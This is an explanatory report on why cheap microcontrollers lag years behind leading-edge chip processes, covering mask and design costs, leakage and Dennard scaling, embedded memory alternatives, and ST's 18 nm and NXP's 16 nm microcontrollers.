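| Node | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | | $43,000 |
| 180 nm | $105,000 | under $100,000 | |
| 90 nm | $560,000 | | $165,000 |
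| 65 nm | $700,000 | $500,000 | |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $800,000 | |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | | |
| 7 nm | | | $10.5 million |

The three sources don't count masks in the same way, so the fall along each row only suggests that mask sets get cheaper as a node ages. But Electronic Design makes a direct comparison and reports that by 2018 a 28 nm mask set cost half as much as when the node was new, and a 55 or 65 nm set cost about a third as much. So as a node ages, the one-off cost of using it falls along with the price of its wafers.

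Estimates of what a mask set costs at the newest nodes differ. AMD's chief technology officer, quoted by Baas, put a 7 nm set at $8 million to $10 million in 2016, but an executive at the Taiwanese foundry UMC gives only $3 million to $5 million for 5 or 7 nm in Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong*. UMC concentrates on older nodes, so his figure is probably second-hand. SemiAnalysis expects sets to approach $40 million at 3 nm.

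Even the 28 nm cost is a serious obstacle for a cheap chip. A $1.2 million mask set adds 12 cents to each of 10 million chips, which is more than the silicon cost on the old node in the example above. Over 100 million chips, it adds about 1 cent each. Companies often have to buy some masks more than once because the first version of a chip has faults. The RP2040 went on sale in its second version, after Raspberry Pi had used the first mainly to test the analogue circuits.

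### What a design costs

The best-known estimates of design cost come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018, IBS estimated that a 5 nm chip cost $542 million to design. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a later estimate for a "fairly large" 2 nm chip. No cheap chip could use these nodes if every design cost that much.

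Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* objects that many such forecasts assumed designs would keep growing until each new chip filled the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. IBS has also cut its own figures, from about $310 million to $106 million for 16/14 nm and from about $85 million to $51 million for 28 nm. Either the early figures were too high or design became much cheaper as engineers got used to each node. SemiAnalysis says it worked with several start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software.

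The $725 million estimate includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, or checking that the design works as intended. A chip that runs a heating element and a few lights needs very little of either.

For a cheap chip, the useful comparison is the cost of the same design on different nodes. Khazraee and colleagues modelled this for four data-centre accelerators, which are chips built for a single task such as Bitcoin mining. Describing and testing the logic takes about the same labour on every node. Turning that logic into a layout costs about 13 cents of labour per logic gate from 250 nm to 28 nm, and twice that at 16 nm. Layout labour for a design with 100,000 gates would cost about $13,000 at any node from 250 nm to 28 nm, and the software tools would add to that.

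Licence fees for ready-made circuits rise sooner. Basic logic cells and memory blocks are usually free at 65 nm and older, but cost about $100,000 at 40 nm and newer. For the Bitcoin chip, one-off costs total $0.6 million at 180 nm, $1.2 million at 65 nm, $2.8 million at 28 nm and $6.5 million at 16 nm. Masks account for more than 80% of the 28 nm total.

In *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff model the effort of layout and checking as growing exponentially with each newer node. They fitted an exponential curve to published costs, so the steady growth is partly an assumption. They also count only the new, unverified transistors in a design, and a microcontroller that reuses licensed circuits has relatively few of those.

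Neither model fits a microcontroller very well. Software can translate a digital design to a new node with fairly little manual work, but suppliers usually design each analogue circuit for a particular foundry's process. Moving a microcontroller to a new process therefore means designing or licensing another analogue-to-digital converter. The Bitcoin chip has no such circuits, so its costs probably understate what a microcontroller maker would pay.

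### How many chips repay the move?

EmbeddedRelated estimated when a newer process would pay off for the RP2040. A 40 nm wafer yields about 20,000 of the chips. The estimate assumes that moving to 28 nm doubles the density of the 56% of the die that shrinks, and that the wafer costs 25% more to make. A wafer then yields about 28,000 chips, and the silicon cost per chip falls from 11.8 to 10.6 cents. If design costs five to ten times as much as the mask set, the move pays off at around 200 million chips. Earlier moves pay off at lower volumes, about 10 million chips for 90 nm to 65 nm and about 50 million for 65 nm to 40 nm.

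A hypothetical 80 mm² processor, with 95% of its area able to shrink, would need to sell only 3 million to 5 million units to justify using 28 nm. The calculation assumes the same one-off costs as for the RP2040, but the move saves far more silicon per chip.

The author describes the estimate as very rough and calls the design cost its weakest part. If we use the Bitcoin chip's one-off costs instead, moving from 40 nm to 28 nm costs only $0.9 million more, and the break-even for the RP2040 falls to about 80 million chips.

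Different wafer prices can reverse the result. Khazraee and colleagues give $4,850 for a 40 nm wafer and $7,600 for a 28 nm one in 2016. That is a gap of 57%, compared with 25% in Jones's estimates of what wafers cost to make, which can differ a lot from what foundries charge. At the 2016 prices, the RP2040's silicon would cost 13% more at 28 nm, and no volume of sales would repay the move. For a die that shrinks by less than a third, the uncertainty about wafer prices matters more than the design cost.

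Moving to a newer process used to be easier to justify. Before about 20 nm, each new node raised the cost of a wafer by 25 to 30%, according to an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. If density doubled at the same time, a chip's silicon got cheaper as long as the parts that didn't shrink took up no more than 54 to 60% of the die. Many microcontrollers would have met that condition, but a typical Texas Instruments chip would have narrowly missed it, based on the company's own figure.

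### Chips already on sale

A company planning a new product must pay for a design and masks on any node, so only the difference in cost between nodes matters. For a chip already in production, the old design and masks are paid for, so the whole cost of the new ones is extra. On EmbeddedRelated's assumptions, the design and masks for a 28 nm version of the RP2040 would cost $7 million to $13 million, whereas the difference between nodes for a new product would be $3 million to $6 million. The existing chip would need to sell another 600 million to 1.1 billion units to recover the $7 million to $13 million.

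The maker also has to requalify the chip, repeating the tests that show it will work reliably for its intended life. The strictest grade for cars covers temperatures from −40 to 150 °C. Customers then have to test their own products again, because a chip with the same functions may differ in its timing, power use or electrical noise. Good figures for requalification alone are scarce. Electronic Design estimates that requalification, licences and development together cost several times as much as the mask set, sometimes more than ten times.

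Customers can easily spend more on the switch than the chipmaker does. In a hypothetical case, 200 customers who each spent $50,000 on testing would spend $10 million in total so that the chipmaker could save a few cents a chip. They would want a lower price in return, and some would refuse to switch.

Supply commitments have a similar effect. Texas Instruments expects its car and industrial customers to need the same products for decades. A chipmaker that has promised to keep supplying a part must keep the old version available, so launching the new-node chip as a separate product often makes more sense. This is one reason typical lag is longer than node lag.

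If a chip sells for long enough, it can earn back the cost of being redesigned for a smaller process more than once. Microchip introduced its PIC16C54 microcontroller in 1989 and later produced versions on smaller nodes. Die photographs show significant changes to the layout, so these versions weren't simple photographic reductions.

Foundries can also force a move to a newer process that wouldn't otherwise be worth its cost. *TSMC to Customers* (Shilov, 2022) reported that TSMC was urging users of its oldest nodes to switch to 28 nm. *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (TrendForce, 2026) relayed Taiwanese press reports that TSMC was converting Fab 15A, its main 28 nm site, to 4 nm. If the reports are right, some customers who switched to 28 nm on TSMC's advice may have to requalify their chips again at another fab.

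### Early movers and chips that may never move

The first chips to move to a newer process are large, mostly digital and sold in great numbers. Apple's A15 phone processor has an area of about 108 mm² and used 5 nm technology in 2021, when the company was selling around 200 million phones a year. Apple's customers will also pay for higher speed and lower power use. The next processor, the A16, reportedly cost 2.4 times as much to make.

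Even a chip that is large enough and mostly digital needs high volume to justify a newer process. In figures from Khazraee and colleagues, moving from 28 nm to 16 nm more than halves the lifetime cost of Bitcoin-mining servers, electricity included. But it adds $3.7 million in one-off costs, so it pays off only for an operator who would otherwise spend more than about $7 million on 28 nm servers.

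Among cheap chips, the best candidates for a newer process are new general-purpose microcontrollers with few pins, little analogue circuitry and sales in the hundreds of millions. The worst are analogue chips and small-volume products of any kind. If a chip sells 100,000 units, one-off costs add $6 to each, even if they total only $0.6 million, as they do for the Bitcoin chip at 180 nm.

Semiconductor Engineering reports much the same pattern. Purely analogue chips tend to stay at 150 or 180 nm, and UMC considers 55 nm the best node for many chips that mix analogue and digital circuits. Power-management chips, which regulate the voltages inside a device, have traditionally used 130 or 180 nm, but some are now moving to 90, 55 and even 40 nm. They are moving because designers are adding digital logic, which takes up a growing share of the die and benefits from the denser node. The analogue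 parts are still as hard to shrink as before.

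## What must change before a process suits low-power chips?

A chip can be cheap to make on a newer process and still be unsuitable for a low-power product. If its transistors leak too much current, it drains a small battery even while idle. If the process can't put permanent memory on the same die, the program must be stored on a second chip. Foundries usually solve both problems eventually, but they start with the fast version of a process because the customers who pay most want speed.

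### Where the energy goes

Every wire and transistor in a digital circuit holds a little electric charge, and switching means filling it or emptying it. The amount of charge is C × V, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuit stores per volt. The supply delivers this charge at voltage V, so filling the circuit takes C × V × V of energy. Half of that turns into heat on the way in, and the other half does so when the charge drains away. Each full cycle therefore costs

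switching energy = C × V²

Halving the voltage cuts this energy to a quarter.

Transistors also leak. A small current flows through them even when they are off, for as long as the chip has power. The power use of the whole chip is then

power = a × C × V² × f + I × V

where C is now the capacitance of all the circuits together, a is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, f is the clock frequency and I is the total leakage current. Stopping the clock cuts the switching power to zero, but the leakage continues.

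### What a shrink used to give

In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM worked out that transistors could shrink without making chips hotter if the voltage fell by the same factor as their dimensions. Suppose that factor is 0.7. The capacitance of a transistor's gate is proportional to the gate's area and inversely proportional to the thickness of the insulator beneath it, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7, of its original value. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third.

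The transistor also gets faster. It has to move 0.49 times as much charge with 0.7 times the current, which takes 0.7 times as long, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The transistor's power and area both fall to 0.49 times their old values. A square millimetre of the new chip holds twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

The table compares this with a shrink at constant voltage. Each figure is relative to the old process. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) derives the rules for the constant-voltage shrink.

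| | Voltage also shrinks | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Switching energy | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 |

Chipmakers followed Dennard's recipe for only about a decade. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the 2 micrometre generation of the early 1980s to the 500 nm generation of the mid-1990s. It then fell in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at 130 nm, and hardly fell after that. Khazraee and colleagues give a figure of 0.9 volts for 28 nm, only about 30% lower than at 130 nm.

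The obstacle was the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering the supply without lowering the threshold slows the circuit. But leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, because of the thermal energy of electrons, which does not decrease as transistors shrink. According to Dennard and colleagues, at high operating temperatures leakage rises tenfold for each drop of about 100 millivolts in the threshold. If a shrink lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.28 volts, each transistor leaks about 16 times as much, and after a second shrink it leaks more than 100 times as much as it did originally.

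By the 90 nm generation, which used a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage was already a significant part of the total power of a hot, fast processor. Dennard and colleagues concluded that lowering the supply and threshold voltages again in the next generation would increase total power at a given speed.

Current also leaked through the gate insulator. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) says this became serious once the insulator was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007, manufacturers began to use materials such as hafnium oxide, which have the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. This solved the problem at the gate but not the one with the threshold.

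Newer processes still reduce switching energy, though by about 30% per generation instead of two thirds. Whether that helps a battery-powered chip depends on how much the chip leaks.

### A sensor that mostly sleeps

Consider a temperature sensor that wakes briefly to take a reading and is awake 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. Its average power is

average power = d × active power + (1 − d) × sleep power

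where d is the fraction of the time it is awake. The figures below are assumptions. The newer chip uses half as much power when awake and four times as much when asleep. The battery is a 3 volt coin cell that holds 225 milliamp-hours, or about 2,430 joules, and the calculation ignores everything in the sensor except the microcontroller.

| | Older process | Newer process |
|---|---|---|
| Active power | 10 mW | 5 mW |
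| Sleep power | 3 µW | 12 µW |
| Average power | 13 µW | 17 µW |
| Battery life | 5.9 years | 4.5 years |

The newer chip halves the energy for each reading but shortens the battery's life by more than a year. If the sensor were awake 1% of the time, the older chip would average about 103 µW and the newer one about 62 µW. The two chips use the same average power when the sensor is awake about 0.18% of the time.

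These sleep figures are realistic. CNX Software's *STMicro STM32U3 ultra-low-power Cortex-M33 MCU achieves 117 Coremark/mW in active mode* (2025) gives 1.6 microamps for one of the STM32U3's sleep modes, which is 4.8 µW at 3 volts.

A process for fast processors is designed to allow some leakage, because a lower threshold voltage lets a chip run at the same speed on a lower supply voltage. If the chip is always busy, the saving in switching energy outweighs the extra leakage up to a point. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at leakage of about 30% of active power. For a chip that is active only 1% of the time and cannot disconnect idle circuits, they put the best threshold about 160 millivolts higher, which cuts leakage by a factor of 100. To keep the same speed, the supply voltage then has to rise by roughly 40%, which doubles the energy of each operation. A temperature sensor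 can often run more slowly instead of using the higher supply voltage.

### Low-power versions of a process

Foundries sell separate low-power versions of their processes. These offer transistors with higher threshold voltages, memory cells that leak less, and ready-made logic circuits that work at low voltage. Designers can also add power gating, which uses large transistors as switches to disconnect idle blocks. RAM must stay powered if the chip will need its contents when it wakes, so memory leakage still matters.

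In September 2014, TSMC launched what it called the first ultra-low-power platform from a foundry, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Launches Ultra-Low Power Technology Platform for IoT and Wearable Devices* (2014). TSMC already had low-leakage versions of its 180 nm and 90 nm processes, and the new platform included 55 nm. It now lists low-power versions from 55 nm down to N4e, part of its 4 nm generation.

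Three of them use FinFETs, the transistors of the newer nodes. The first was N12e, which TSMC traces to a 16 nm process from 2013. *TSMC unveils process technology for IoT use* (Rogerson, 2020) reported in September 2020 that N12e was in risk production, an early stage of manufacturing before a foundry has fully qualified a process. N6e belongs to the 7 nm family. TSMC was still developing it in 2022, according to *TSMC FinFlex, N2 Process Innovations Debut at 2022 North America Technology Symposium* (wallstreet-online, 2022), and TSMC says production started in 2024. TSMC's list has no date for N4e.

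The retuning can make a large difference. TSMC's N12e uses 55% less power than the company's low-leakage 22 nm process at the same speed, and its memory leaks less than half as much. With those reductions, the older chip in the sensor example would average 6 µW instead of 13, and its battery would last almost 13 years, assuming all of its sleep power is memory leakage. The reductions are TSMC's own figures, probably for favourable circuits, but at least leakage and active power fall together, unlike in the example.

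### Transistors that leak less

Higher thresholds reduce leakage at the cost of speed. A better-shaped transistor can improve both.

In a planar transistor, the older design, current flows between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a channel at the surface of the silicon. The gate lies flat on top. When the gate is very short, the drain also starts to influence the channel, and current can leak through deeper silicon that the gate barely controls. TSMC says planar transistors are generally used in processes of 20 or 22 nm and above.

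In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers both sides and the top. No part of the channel is far from the gate, so the transistor turns off more completely. Designers can then lower the threshold voltage, and with it the supply voltage, without increasing leakage.

Fins are expensive to build. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits*, Vipin Tiwari of the memory company SST calls the cost gap between planar 28 nm and 14 or 16 nm FinFET processes a barrier to adoption.

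FD-SOI, short for fully depleted silicon on insulator, reaches a similar result with a flat transistor. The manufacturer starts with a wafer that has a layer of oxide buried just below the surface. The silicon above the oxide is so thin that the gate controls all of it, and the oxide blocks the deeper path. Dennard and colleagues studied a design with a gate 25 nm long, in which the silicon and the oxide were each 10 nm thick.

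The thin oxide also lets the silicon beneath it work as a second gate, because a voltage applied there shifts the threshold of the transistors above. A chip can lower its thresholds to run faster and raise them before entering sleep mode. It can also correct for manufacturing variations, which leave some dies much leakier than others.

FD-SOI doesn't require a new node. *Essential Roles, Challenges and Development of Embedded MCU Micro-Systems* (2020) describes a 65 nm version from Renesas, the Japanese chipmaker where Kono, Taito and Hidaka, who wrote the paper, work. They report that it draws about a tenth of the active and standby current of conventional low-power processes at the same performance, and that products using it were already on sale. If the figure is even roughly right, a sensor made this way at 65 nm could run longer on a battery than one made on an ordinary process several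 nodes newer. Battery life alone is therefore a weak reason to expect low-power chips to move to the newest nodes.

### Lower voltage, and what tests measured

N12e can run at 0.4 volts, which cuts switching energy to a fifth of what it would be at 0.9 volts for the same capacitance. But transistors slow down sharply as the supply voltage approaches their threshold voltage, and small differences between them begin to matter. Dennard and colleagues calculated that allowing for 100 millivolts of uncertainty in the threshold roughly doubles the energy of each operation. RAM cells also become unreliable at low voltage. And because a slower circuit leaks current for longer during each task, the energy per task rises again below some voltage.

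Tests of whole chips show how easily the rest of a microcontroller can use up the saving. *ULPMark-CoreProfile*, from the industry consortium EEMBC, tests a microcontroller that wakes once a second to do a small job. The score is 1,000 divided by the average power in microwatts. A companion test adds peripherals, the circuits that convert signals, keep time and exchange data with other chips.

Riemenschneider (2018), in *Benchmarking ULP Microcontroller*, ran both tests for a German electronics magazine. One of the chips was Ambiq's Apollo, which operates some of its transistors below their threshold voltage. It clearly led the processor test. In the peripheral test it did badly:

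- To collect 64 readings from its analogue-to-digital converter and send out a few pulses, the Apollo used 28.6 microjoules, almost twice as much as competing chips with Arm processors.
- On a heavier task, with fast pulses and a data transfer, it used 210 microjoules, three to four times as much as the others.

The main cause was that the Apollo lacked a circuit, which the competing chips had, for moving readings into memory while the processor slept. It could hold only eight readings before it had to wake its processor to move them. Texas Instruments' MSP430FR, which has a weaker 16-bit processor, did much better on this test than on the processor test. Its score of 63.7 corresponds to an average power of 15.7 µW.

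These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the process, because the chips also differ in design. EEMBC's processor test can also mislead about battery life, because it keeps the chip awake about 3% of the time, 30 times as much as the sensor in the example. At 3%, the newer chip in that example would use slightly over half as much power as the older one, but in the sensor, it would drain its battery sooner.

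The STM32U3's manufacturer reports a more recent figure of 117 CoreMarks per milliwatt. CoreMark is a standard program whose score counts completed runs per second, so each run uses about 8.5 microjoules. CNX Software points out that the accompanying comparison chart doesn't name the competitors.

### Why flash stops shrinking

A microcontroller also has to keep its program when the power is off. Most store it in embedded flash, which is on the same die as the processor. A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons behind an insulator. Trapped electrons raise the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the cell as a 0 or a 1 depending on that voltage.

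The insulator in a flash cell has to be thick enough to hold the electrons for ten or twenty years. Pushing electrons through it takes about 10 volts, far more than the supply provides, so the chip needs charge pumps, which are circuits that build up a high voltage in steps. The pumps and their switches need large transistors with thick insulators. None of this shrinks much on a newer process. Clarke's *ST microcontrollers go to 18nm FDSOI with phase-change memory* gives the large cell and the area of the charge pumps as two reasons flash has trouble below 40 nm. The pumps are a particular burden for small chips, because even a memory of a few kilobytes needs them.

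The high voltage also wears out the insulation between wires. Kono and colleagues explain that this happens sooner with each node because the wires get closer together while the write voltage stays the same. Renesas partly solved the problem at 28 nm by lowering the erase voltage when the chip is hot, which is when the insulation wears fastest. Erasing is slowest in the cold, so the chip keeps the higher voltage for low temperatures. This tripled the insulation's expected life.

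Most types of embedded flash stopped shrinking at around 90 nm. But Renesas shrank one type from 150 nm to 28 nm and built working test arrays with FinFETs at 16/14 nm, so the limit is mostly cost. Sam Geha of the chipmaker Cypress told Semiconductor Engineering that embedded flash needs 8 to 13 extra masks at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. If a 28 nm process otherwise used 45 masks, adding flash would require 20% to 40% more masks in every set and extra manufacturing steps on every wafer, even though the flash takes up only part of the die.

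A designer can avoid the problem by putting the flash on a separate chip, as Raspberry Pi does with its 40 nm RP2040. The second chip can use whatever old process suits flash best, but it takes up space on the circuit board, and sending data between the chips uses extra power. Reading a program from a separate chip is also slower, and someone with access to the board can intercept the program as it is read. Putting both dies in one package saves space but complicates the supply chain.

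### Three replacements for flash

Phase-change, magnetic and resistive memory store a bit as high or low electrical resistance instead of trapped charge. They generally need fewer extra masks than flash, and rewriting them takes less time and usually less energy.

Phase-change memory stores data in a small piece of a glass-like compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A pulse of current heats the compound and leaves it either amorphous, with disordered atoms, or crystalline. The amorphous state has a high resistance and the crystalline state a low one, as STMicroelectronics' *STM32V8, The 1st 18-nm Cortex-M85 with PCM* explains. Since heat writes the data, heat from outside or from a neighbouring cell might also corrupt it, and the technology has long had a reputation for losing data this way.

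Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores each bit in two magnetic layers separated by a very thin insulator. The resistance is low when both layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when the directions are opposite. A current writes a bit by reversing one of the layers. The two resistances are fairly close, which makes reading harder, and a strong magnet nearby can disturb the data. Ambiq's later Apollo4 family of chips for battery-powered devices is made on TSMC's low-leakage 22 nm process and runs programs directly from MRAM.

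Resistive memory, or RRAM, forms and breaks a conducting path through an insulating layer. Synopsys' *Flash Forward* rates it as the cheapest and densest option, but less reliable than MRAM in extreme conditions. That combination should suit consumer gadgets better than cars. (Synopsys sells design software and memory circuits, so it has an interest in all of them. STMicroelectronics claims that its phase-change memory takes half the area of either alternative.)

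All three have to keep their data through soldering. A factory often loads the program before it solders the chip to a board, and soldering can expose the chip to 260 °C for about three minutes. Kono and colleagues considered this a major challenge in 2020, since a cell that retains data better when heated generally takes more energy to rewrite.

### ST's 18 nm microcontroller

In November 2025, the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) announced the STM32V8, the first microcontroller made with 18 nm technology. It needed nearly every change described so far.

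ST developed the process with Samsung. Their researchers presented it at a conference in December 2021, according to Clarke. ST already had phase-change memory in 28 nm FD-SOI chips for cars, while its leading general-purpose microcontrollers used 40 nm and ordinary flash. ST decided flash would cost too much at 18 nm.

STMicroelectronics says its new 18 nm process makes permanent memory 2.5 times as dense and digital logic three times as dense as its 40 nm process does, with over 50% more performance for the same power. If "40 nm" and "18 nm" were real lengths on the chip, the logic would be (40/18)², or about 4.9, times as dense. The 4 MB of phase-change memory on the STM32V8 takes up about as much room as 1.6 MB of flash would at 40 nm, if the 2.5-fold figure holds for the whole memory block.

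The process also supports analogue circuits at 3 volts. The chip's fast transistors can't withstand that voltage, so the manufacturer has to add transistors with thicker insulators. Without them, a microcontroller would need extra chips to work with 3 volt sensors, batteries and signals. The analogue circuits still don't shrink well, but they can stay on the same chip. ST says that when it announced the process, no other technology below 20 nm could support 3 volt analogue circuits.

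FD-SOI helps mainly by reducing leakage. Leakage rises steeply with temperature, so this matters for a chip like the STM32V8, which can run with its silicon at up to 140 °C. The transistors are also flat, so the process avoids the cost of building fins.

The resulting microcontroller, the STM32V8, runs at 800 MHz and has 1.5 MB of RAM, according to Electronic Design's *Micro Leverages FD-SOI and Phase-Change Memory* (2025), and completes 5,072 CoreMark runs per second. The chip in the disposable vape runs at 24 MHz and has one five-hundredth of the RAM. ST is aiming the STM32V8 at factory automation, robots and motor control. SpaceX already uses it in laser links between its Starlink satellites, partly because phase-change memory and FD-SOI tolerate radiation well. The links carry up to 25 gigabits a second over 4,000 km.

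The STM32V8 shows that an 18 nm microcontroller is possible, but it is not much of a test of whether 18 nm suits devices with small batteries. ST expects the process to help ultra-low-power chips too. If a chip does 50% more work at the same power, each task takes a third less energy. In the sensor example, that would cut the average active power from 10 to 6.7 µW. The battery would then last longer than with the old chip only if the new chip's sleep power stayed below about 6.3 µW, roughly twice the old figure. That seems achievable with FD-SOI, though it depends on how much RAM the chip has to keep powered during sleep.

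STMicroelectronics' schedule slipped slightly. The company originally planned to send samples to selected customers in the second half of 2024 and start production in the second half of 2025. At the launch in November 2025, it was offering early access to selected customers and planned to supply major equipment makers from the first quarter of 2026 and everyone else later.

### NXP's 16 nm chip for cars

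NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, combined FinFETs with magnetic memory (MRAM) instead. It unveiled its S32K5 family in March 2025, eight months before the STM32V8, and called it the car industry's first 16 nm FinFET microcontroller with embedded MRAM (NXP, 2025). It planned to send samples to its main customers in the third quarter.

| | STM32V8 | S32K5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 18 nm FD-SOI | 16 nm FinFET |
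| Permanent memory | Phase-change | Magnetic |
| Maximum clock | 800 MHz | 800 MHz |
| Rewrites | 10,000 for code, 100,000 for data | Up to 1 million |
| Data retention | 20 years | 20 years at 150 °C |
| Main market | Industrial equipment | Cars |

The S32K5's rewrite and retention figures are the ones NXP (2023) gave for the memory technology when it announced its work with TSMC. All the memory figures come from the manufacturers.

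NXP chose MRAM mainly for its write speed. Carmakers increasingly send new software to cars they have already sold, and the car may be out of use while the update installs. NXP says that writing 20 MB of new code takes about three seconds with MRAM, compared with about a minute with flash. It also saves time in the factory, where every chip needs its first program. ST's memory allows far fewer rewrites than MRAM, but its limit of 10,000 is more than enough for a daily software update for 20 years.

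The NXP chip also shows that MRAM can work at high temperatures. By about 2023, TSMC had a version rated for 150 °C, the strictest temperature that carmakers ask for. Five years earlier, Geha, who had worked on MRAM himself, had told Semiconductor Engineering that it was "never going to work at high temp".

Neither company's customers are especially sensitive to a price difference of a few cents. In the same article, the memory analyst Jim Handy said that most microcontrollers used processes of 130 nm or larger, where flash works well. If the ten-cent CH32V003 really is a 90 nm chip, its successors could move to 55 nm and then 40 nm before they needed a new kind of memory. Flash is probably not holding back the cheapest microcontrollers today, but it could delay the step after 40 nm.

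ST is also keeping its older 40 nm flash process. In a November 2026 press release, reproduced in 24matins' *STMicroelectronics annonce sa plateforme de microcontrôleurs unifiée* (2026), the company says it will build future STM32 chips on that process, on 18 nm FD-SOI with phase-change memory, and on TSMC processes with embedded memory.

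## How many years behind are cheap chips?

New process nodes have usually reached phones costing less than $200 two or three years after first volume production. They have taken seven to ten years to reach STMicroelectronics' general-purpose microcontrollers, and may take about twenty to reach ten-cent microcontrollers. These figures measure the delay before a node reaches each type of product, but most chips on sale use older processes.

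### First use, node by node

The table gives the year each node entered volume production and the year it first appeared in each of four kinds of cheap device. The number in brackets is the node lag, in years since volume production first began anywhere. A blank means the kind of device skipped the node, did not exist when the node was new, has not reached it, or has no firm date.

| Node | First anywhere | First at TSMC | Phones under $200 | Raspberry Pi computers | STM32 microcontrollers | Ten-cent microcontrollers |
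|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 1999 | | | 2007 (8) | unknown |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 2001 | | | | unknown |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 2004 | | | 2010 (7) | by 2023 (at most 20) |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 2006 | | | | unknown |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | 2008 | | 2012 (5) | 2016 (9) | unknown |
| 28 nm | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 (3) | 2019 (9) | | unknown |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (2) | 2023 (9) | 2024 (10) | |
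| 10 nm | 2016 | 2017 | | | | |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2018 | 2020 (2) | | | |
| 5/4 nm | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 (3) | | | |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2022 | | | | |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 2025 | | | | |

The dates for first production anywhere are from WikiChip. The TSMC dates are from TSMC, except those for 180 to 90 nm, which are from SemiWiki's *TSMC Logic Technology Wiki*, and those for 16 and 10 nm, which are from CSET. The two columns never differ by more than a year. Most cheap chips come from foundries, so some readers may prefer the TSMC dates, which would shorten each lag by up to a year.

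The phones are Motorola's Moto G (2013), Xiaomi's Redmi 4 Prime (2016), Realme's V3 (2020) and Xiaomi's Redmi 12 5G (2023). Their lag stayed at two or three years for a decade, but it may now be growing. The 3 nm process entered production in 2022, and apparently no phone in this price range had used it by the end of 2025.

Some cheap phones have a much longer lag. Xiaomi's Redmi 14C, launched in 2024, has a 12 nm processor, and 12 nm is a refinement of the 16 nm generation, so the phone was about ten years behind. The Redmi 12 5G, launched a year earlier at a similar price, was three years behind.

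### One company, three lags

Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers on a single circuit board. Its first model, released in 2012, used a 40 nm processor, five years after 40 nm chips first went into production. The Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 moved to 28 nm and 16 nm, each nine years after chips of that generation first appeared. With only three points, it's hard to call this a trend, especially since the first processor was an existing Broadcom multimedia chip.

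The company's cheaper products are further behind. The $15 Zero 2 W, launched in 2021, went back to a 40 nm processor, 14 years after the node's first production. The RP2350 microcontroller, which costs about a dollar, came out in 2024 and also uses 40 nm, putting it 17 years behind. TSMC (2008) announced volume production at 40 nm in November 2008, for products in "global consumer electronics, mobile, and computer end markets".

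Raspberry Pi already sells a 16 nm chip, so the costs of a small die with many connection pads are a more likely reason for the RP2350's older process than lack of access. The Zero 2 W uses an older process because it reuses the processor design of the Raspberry Pi 3, whose development costs had already been paid.

### Microcontrollers over fifteen years

STM32 is ST's main family of 32-bit microcontrollers, and following one family avoids comparing very different products. ST launched it in 2007 at 180 nm, so the eight-year lag at that node mostly reflects the launch date. The family's later moves to smaller nodes better show how far cheap chips trail.

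STMicroelectronics reached 90 nm in 2010 with the F-2, which ran at 120 MHz. In October 2016, it announced the 40 nm STM32H7, with 1 MB of RAM and up to 2 MB of flash. The new chip ran at 400 MHz and was more than twice as fast as the previous flagship, according to *STM32H7, the Most Powerful Cortex-M7 MCU, Breaks the 2000-point Threshold in CoreMark* (STMicroelectronics, 2016). By then, other manufacturers had started, or were about to start, mass-producing 10 nm chips (STMicroelectronics, 2016).

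In December 2024, STMicroelectronics (2024) introduced the STM32N6. According to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6*, it was the company's first microcontroller on a 16 nm FinFET process, and it runs at 800 MHz with 4.2 MB of RAM. *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML* notes that it has no flash on the chip. Most microcontrollers move to a new process only once it supports on-chip permanent memory, so leaving that memory out let ST reach this generation a year before the STM32V8.

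Foundry customers who wanted that memory on the same die waited slightly longer. TSMC reports that its 16 nm magnetic memory passed car-grade tests in 2025, and that resistive memory on N12e, the low-power process derived from 16 nm, passed consumer-grade tests the same year. CSET dates mass production of TSMC's 16 nm processors to the third quarter of 2015, so the memory came about ten years after the transistors.

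The STM32 lag rose from seven years at 90 nm to nine at 40 nm and ten at 16 nm. The trend is flatter when counted in generations. The leading edge was three full generations ahead of the 90 nm chips when they came out in 2010 (65, 45 and 32 nm), four ahead of the 40 nm chips in 2016 (28, 20, 14 and 10 nm), and still four ahead of the 16 nm chips in 2024 (10, 7, 5 and 3 nm).

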